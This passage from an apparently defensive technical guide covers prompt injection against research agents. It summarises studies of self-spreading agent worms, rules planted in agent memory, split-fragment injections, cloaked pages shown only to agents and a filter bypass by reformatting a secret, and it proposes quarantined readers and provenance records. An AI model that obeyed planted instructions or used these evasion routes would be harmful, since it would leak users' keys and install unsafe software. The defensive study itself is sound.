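Personal data is harder to remove because names have no fixed format and are often essential. In MosaicLeaks, removing every name from the privacy-trained agent's queries reduced leaks further, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Removing every name from web pages would also hide who wrote a benchmark or made a library. For most technical research, it makes more sense to remove private contact details and keep the names of people and organisations responsible for published work.

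### Protecting the storage key

In the compression example, the scanner should replace the storage key in the team's notes with [STORAGE_KEY_1] before the agent reads them. If the white text on the web page leads the agent to put the key in an address, the attacker gets only the placeholder. If the scanner misses the key, an address check like Safe Url's should still stop the request, because the address would be new. If the research is split into two stages, the agent that reads the live web page never has the notes.

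The rest of the notes need protection too. An agent that can read them might search for libraries that suit the company's processors, for its storage supplier's file limits, and for ways to handle its daily volume of logs. None of these queries contains the key, but together they describe the company's systems. In a two-stage process, the engineer decides which details to include in the public request. The type of processor may be necessary, but the supplier's name probably isn't.

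The scanner also protects other people's secrets. If a user has pasted their own cloud key into a bug report on the little-known library's issue tracker, the scanner replaces the key and discards the original, and the agent can still learn about the bug. On the library's download page, the scanner may hide a checksum that the engineer needs, but the engineer can get it from the page itself or from the software's stored copy.

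The engineer should also cancel the company's key and issue a new one, because removing it from the notes doesn't remove any copies that people or earlier agent runs have already made.

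## Can a report warn of hostile text without passing it on?

Suppose the agent in the compression example recognises the white text as an attack and leaves the storage key alone. Its report should warn the engineer, but quoting the hidden instructions could pass the attack on. The company might also use a second agent that reads these reports and installs the recommended software on servers that hold the real key. That agent would then read the attacker's instructions in a document the company itself produced.

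The same could happen if the engineer pastes the report into a chat assistant or saves it in an agent's memory. Luo and colleagues treat handing over a report as a trust boundary, because people and other agents use the report as a conclusion. A pipeline that screens only web pages would miss an attack in one of its own reports.

### Hostile text that spreads between agents

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, trace this kind of spread to two attacks from 2024. Morris II used prompts that made AI applications reproduce them, and Prompt Infection passed instructions directly from one model to another. Neither attack lasted beyond a session, so Zha and Wang studied agents that keep files between sessions. Their attack starts with one message in a shared chat:

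1. An agent reads the message and saves the hostile text, or its own version of it, in a file.
2. The agent's software loads that file at the next scheduled check for unfinished work.
3. The agent posts the text in the chat.
4. Another agent reads the post and saves its own copy.

The attack spread through chains of three agents in each of three open-source frameworks, and through a chain that crossed from one framework to another. It needed no human action after the first message. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but Zha and Wang don't give the number of attempts, and these models are now old. Turning off messaging stopped the spread but left the saved text in place. Turning off file writing kept the text from being saved but didn't stop the spread.

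Paraphrasing hostile text does not reliably protect agents from it. Zha and Wang optimised their attack text to survive summaries and paraphrases, and it kept more of its effect than ordinary attack text did. Agents also obeyed saved text more often when their software loaded it as part of the user's message. An agent could likewise be more likely to obey text in a report that a user gives it.

*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a similar attack that can start from a web page. But agents don't always pass on what they read. In a small test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026), one agent in a group chat revealed a secret, and the two others did not repeat it.

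### Planted rules in an agent's memory

*MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that an agent may save an outside instruction as a rule and apply it in a later session, after the original page is gone. By then, the rule may look like the user's own preference. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack in which a single interaction plants a memory that steers later answers.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with rules that are already in their memory files. The researchers created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules: make every new program print the user's private key, install an outdated package with known security flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. They then gave the agent an ordinary task, ten times for each rule and model.

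The last column comes from separate runs of three sessions. It shows how often a rule was still in memory at the end, averaged over the three rules.

| Model | Added the key-printing code | Installed the package | Recommended the card | Rule still in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
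| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

With only ten trials, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The last column is more informative because it shows that a model can refuse a rule without removing it. In one run, Opus 4.7 correctly identified the credit card rule as an injection, gave its file and line numbers, and offered to delete it. It left that decision to the user, so the rule stayed in place and a weaker model could have obeyed it in the next session. The warning also named the card, so an agent that read the warning would see the advertised brand again.

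GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but it once moved the rule into the most trusted file in the workspace. Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, apparently because a program from the first session already contained it.

Gadgil and colleagues could not reliably get outside content to change the memory files, so planting a rule may be the hardest step for an attacker. But users also copy settings from public forums and ask agents to save conclusions. If a user saved a report that quotes an attack, the attack text would enter memory with the user's approval.

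### Instructions in pieces

Screening each quotation before it enters a report can miss an instruction that an attacker has divided among several quotations. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, split each instruction into two fragments, added a cue for the agent to combine them, and surrounded the fragments with thousands of words of harmless text. An automated attacker revised the fragments and cue after each failure, with up to 129 runs of the agent per attack.

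The attack succeeded in 61.4% of scenarios, averaged over seven models. The rate was 32.8% when the attacker searched in the same way but kept the instruction whole. The attack succeeded least often against GPT-5.6 Luna, at 8.6%. Fragments that the attacker did not revise succeeded in 5.1% of scenarios.

Lee and colleagues also put the fragments in separate tool outputs, as if the agent had found them on different pages. They repeated each fragment and added a short text encouraging the agent to connect related information. The success rate was then 40.7–47.6%, depending on the amount of harmless text, although GPT-5.6 Luna never complied.

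A research report quotes many pages, so it could gather the fragments of an attack split across those pages and pass them to the next agent. Nobody has tested this attack through a finished report. In tests on four models, fragments never worked without the harmless text around them, so a short report may be safer than a long one. But screening quotations one at a time is not enough.

### A record instead of a quotation

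The alternative is to warn with a provenance flag, a short structured warning about a source or claim, and keep the hostile words out of the report. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, developed the main component. They start from the two-model pattern, but let the quarantined reader return numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the model that acts. It may not return free text to that model. A research pipeline could use this as follows:

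1. Software fetches the page, saves it in restricted storage and gives it a number. It also calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the page changes.
2. A quarantined reader reads the page and fills in a form by choosing from permitted values.
3. Ordinary code rejects any form with an unknown value, an extra field or a number outside its range.
4. The code adds what it can determine without the reader, such as the source class and the position of any hidden text.
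5. Software turns the values into warnings that the developers wrote in advance.

The record for the page with white text might look like this:

| Field | Value | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Page | 93 | Software |
| Hash | 7c1e… | Software |
| Fetched | 5 December 2026, 09:14 UTC, by fetcher 2 | Software |
| Text position | Characters 4,210–4,655 | Software |
| Source class | Unknown domain | Software |
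| Claim status | Asserted | Reader |
| Reason code | Hidden text for AI readers | Reader and software |
| Permitted use | Do not use | Software |

Eight reason codes would cover the cases in this example: no problem found, hidden text for AI readers, visible text for AI readers, a request for private data, a request to run something, different pages for different visitors, undisclosed promotion, and "other", which sends the page to a person.

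The software ranks the permitted uses of a page from strictest to loosest: "do not use", "lead only", "recommend a trial" and "base a recommendation on it". The source class, the claim status and the reason code each set a limit, and the software applies the strictest. The reader can therefore restrict the use of a page but can't exceed the limit for its source class.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on three agents. The percentages show tasks completed without an attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

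| Agent | Tasks, ordinary design | Tasks, restricted reader | Attacks, ordinary design | Attacks, restricted reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent received two scores out of ten for each customer review, one for support and one for relevance. It still read the rest of the product page, so its result of zero successful attacks applies only to attacks in reviews. The bug-fixing agent lost far more performance because details in a bug report often matter. Research questions can also depend on such details, so a pipeline that reduced every page to codes would probably write poor reports.

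A better arrangement produces two outputs. The engineer gets a written report that discusses sound sources in full and uses standard warnings for flagged ones. The next agent gets only the records, because the screen may have missed an attack in an unflagged source.

### How much a fixed field can carry

A field with n permitted values can carry at most log₂ n bits. Costa and colleagues use the same idea to rank outputs in FIDES. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit, while free text has no limit. The table assumes that free text can use the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard.

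| What the reader may return | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A reason code | 8 | 3 bits |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| A reason code and one of four claim statuses | 32 | 5 bits |
| Reason codes for 200 pages | 8²⁰⁰ | 600 bits |
| 200 characters of free text | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

Two hundred characters can hold about 35 English words, easily enough for a complete instruction, whereas three bits can only select one of eight meanings the developers have already chosen.

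Long lists need a limit, since 600 bits could in principle encode a message. Jacob and colleagues recommend a small maximum length, even though the next model would have to decode the message and would normally see only a list of warnings. Numbers need a limited range too, because a long enough number can encode any text.

However, a form's capacity doesn't measure the harm it can cause. If the form has a field for whether a program is safe to install, one wrong bit can put malware on a server. The form should record what the page contains and leave the decision to rules or people.

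### What can still get through

Citations normally include titles, author names and web addresses, all of which an attacker can write. Jacob and colleagues solved a similar problem with file names by having the reader return a file's number from a list made by trusted software. A research pipeline can likewise call a source "page 93" in everything a model reads. Software can show the title and address to the engineer without putting them in a model's context.

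Product names need the same treatment. Where possible, the reader should choose from a list of known packages. A name that isn't on the list should go to a person, because a new product may be a real discovery.

A model that describes an attack in its own words may repeat enough of it to cause harm. Searching the finished report for the original wording catches only exact copies. Qiao and colleagues gave a chatbot a secret code and a filter that blocked any answer containing the code. An attack got past the filter in all five attempts by having the chatbot format the code differently.

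The most difficult problem is a false value that the form allows. Hostile text could persuade the reader to report that it found no problem, or to call a claim "replicated" when nobody has repeated the test. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception. Several precautions can limit it:

- Software compares the extracted text with the visible page and sets the hidden-text code itself, whatever the reader returns.
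- A claim counts as replicated only if the software finds records from two different testers.
- When many sources give a score, the software uses the median, as Jacob and colleagues did with reviews, so that one extreme value has little effect.

None of these would catch a false speed that the page's author stated in plain sight. The engineer still needs a trial.

### Keeping flags attached

A model can easily drop a warning when it condenses twenty pages into one paragraph. Software should therefore store warnings as flags outside the prose and give each claim a number. When a model combines claims 3 and 8, it has to list both numbers, and the software attaches the flags from both. If the model lists no numbers, the software attaches the flags from everything the model read.

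This follows the rule in FIDES that a result takes the most restrictive labels of its inputs. Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of text. A result's label combines the lists from all its inputs, so the label on a summary of the *lzbench* results and the forum post would list the benchmark's developers and anyone with a forum account. A pipeline could also record which source prompted each search, as the provenance-tagging experiment did.

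Combining flags must not make a good source look bad. Costa and colleagues allow a separate label for each field, so one claim in a report can be flagged without affecting the others. If the *lzbench* figures also support a claim on the flagged page, the software should judge that claim from the *lzbench* record alone.

Zha and Wang propose similar controls for memory. A model may suggest an entry, but only software can move it into trusted memory, and only after checking its format, source, scope, authority and expiry date. Free-form instructions fail the format check. The software also stops an agent from loading a file containing outside text while the agent can still take high-risk actions. Zha and Wang report that their defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated in one framework, but give no figures for its effect on ordinary work.

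A research agent constantly rereads notes based on web pages, so under this rule it could not install software or send messages. That is acceptable for an agent that only needs to search, read and write.

### Checking the page from somewhere else

The engineer may open a flagged page and find nothing wrong if the site shows agents a different page. For *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a site that showed people ordinary software documentation but showed agents a page asking them to prove their identity with a secret from the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three models tested (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro), though Zychlinski doesn't report how many times he ran each one.

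Such a site can recognise an agent by the name it declares, its network address, traces of automation software or the way it moves around a page. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) describes detection systems that combine several of these signals.

A second fetch can expose the difference only if it is independent of the first. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unique codes on their own web pages and recorded every request. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages fetched for other users, sometimes for a day or more. Fetching a page again through the same service may therefore return the same stored copy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers also identified themselves by name, which makes it easy for a site to treat them differently.

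The second request should come from another network and use an ordinary browser. The record should identify both fetchers, which can be difficult. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that Claude used text that another company, Brave, had crawled.

A difference between two copies doesn't prove an attack. Websites can serve different content to automation software, according to earlier research cited in *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), and pages change because of advertisements, location or an update. Services may also read only part of a page. Chen and colleagues found that xAI read only the first 0.5 megabytes and that no service read text that appears only after a page runs its scripts. The reason code should therefore report only that the copies differ, unless the agent's copy contains extra text addressed to AI readers.

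Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their technical details so that sites can't recognise them. This would make attacks harder, but it would also stop honest site owners from identifying and refusing bots. A pipeline can avoid most of this conflict by making a second fetch only for pages that affect a decision, or by asking the engineer to open those pages.

### What provenance standards add

PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, gives programs a common way to describe where data came from. It links things to the activities that produced them and to the people or software responsible. In the example, the stored page and its record are things, fetching and reading are activities, and the fetcher and quarantined reader are the software responsible. An auditor could follow these links from a recommendation back to a page.

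PROV doesn't restrict what people write in its descriptive fields. A record that copied the hostile page's title into one of them would comply with the standard and still pass on the attack. Developers would need to add the lists of permitted values themselves.

Content Credentials is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity for attaching a signed history to a file, such as a photograph. Anyone can check who signed the history and whether the file has changed since. But a signature doesn't show that the content is true or harmless, and a missing one means little because most web pages have none.

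Signatures would be more useful inside the company. If the pipeline signs each record, the installing agent's software can reject a forged record that claims a library has passed its checks.

### When an auditor needs the original words

A security team can't investigate an attack from a reason code alone. It may need the exact wording to find related pages, improve a screen or determine who was responsible. Sören Auer, the conference reviewer, blamed a paper's authors for hidden text that the conference organisers had planted. He could have made the same mistake if he had seen only a code for hidden text. Codes can also hide the quarantined reader's errors, and a site's owner should be able to challenge a false accusation.

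These are good reasons to keep the original, but it doesn't need to appear in the report. The page number and text position let an authorised person find the words, and the hash lets them confirm that nobody has changed the stored copy. An intact copy matters most when a site serves a different page to agents, because it may be the only evidence.

The viewer should show the text without working links, and no agent with tools should have access to the storage. A team that wants a model's help to analyse an attack can use one without tools or private data. Someone could still copy the text into an email that an assistant will read, so the viewer should include a warning and record who opens each page.

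Pages saved in restricted storage may contain strangers' passwords or personal details, so the company needs to set a date for deleting them. Outsiders also have to trust a published report's warning because they can't check the evidence. The publisher could give the hash and let other researchers apply for access to the evidence, though this is slower than printing it.

### From the page to the decision

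The engineer first lists the criteria as compression speed, file size, licence and support for the company's processors. The research runs in two stages, with the storage key removed from the team's notes. Suppose the first, public stage also finds a preprint whose authors ran *lzbench* themselves and got similar speeds for zstd. The software then produces five records.

| Source | Source class | Claim status | Reason code | Permitted use |
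|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lzbench* results | Vendor page | Replicated | No problem found | Recommend a trial |
| Preprint with a second *lzbench* run | Preprint | Replicated | No problem found | Recommend a trial |
| The little-known library's own page | Vendor page | Measured once | No problem found | Lead only |
| Forum post: "40% faster" | User-generated page | Asserted | No problem found | Lead only |
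| Page with white text | Unknown domain | Asserted | Hidden text for AI readers | Do not use |

*lzbench* counts as a vendor page because its author also wrote Lizard, one of the compressors it tests. The limit for a vendor's comparison with rivals is "lead only", but support from another source raises it to "recommend a trial", the same limit as for a preprint. The second run supports the *lzbench* figures, but nobody has repeated the little-known library's test.

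The report from the second, private stage recommends trying zstd at a stated compression level. It mentions the little-known library as a lead but leaves out the 40% figure. The engineer also gets a standard warning that page 93 contained hidden text for AI readers and played no part in the recommendation.

The engineer tests zstd on a sample of the company's logs and, out of curiosity, runs the little-known library on an isolated machine. Suppose zstd is fast enough and the other library is no faster on text. The engineer then approves zstd. The installing agent receives a package number and version from the company's approved list, but never the report or the white text. The security team can open page 93 in the viewer. The engineer also replaces the old storage key.
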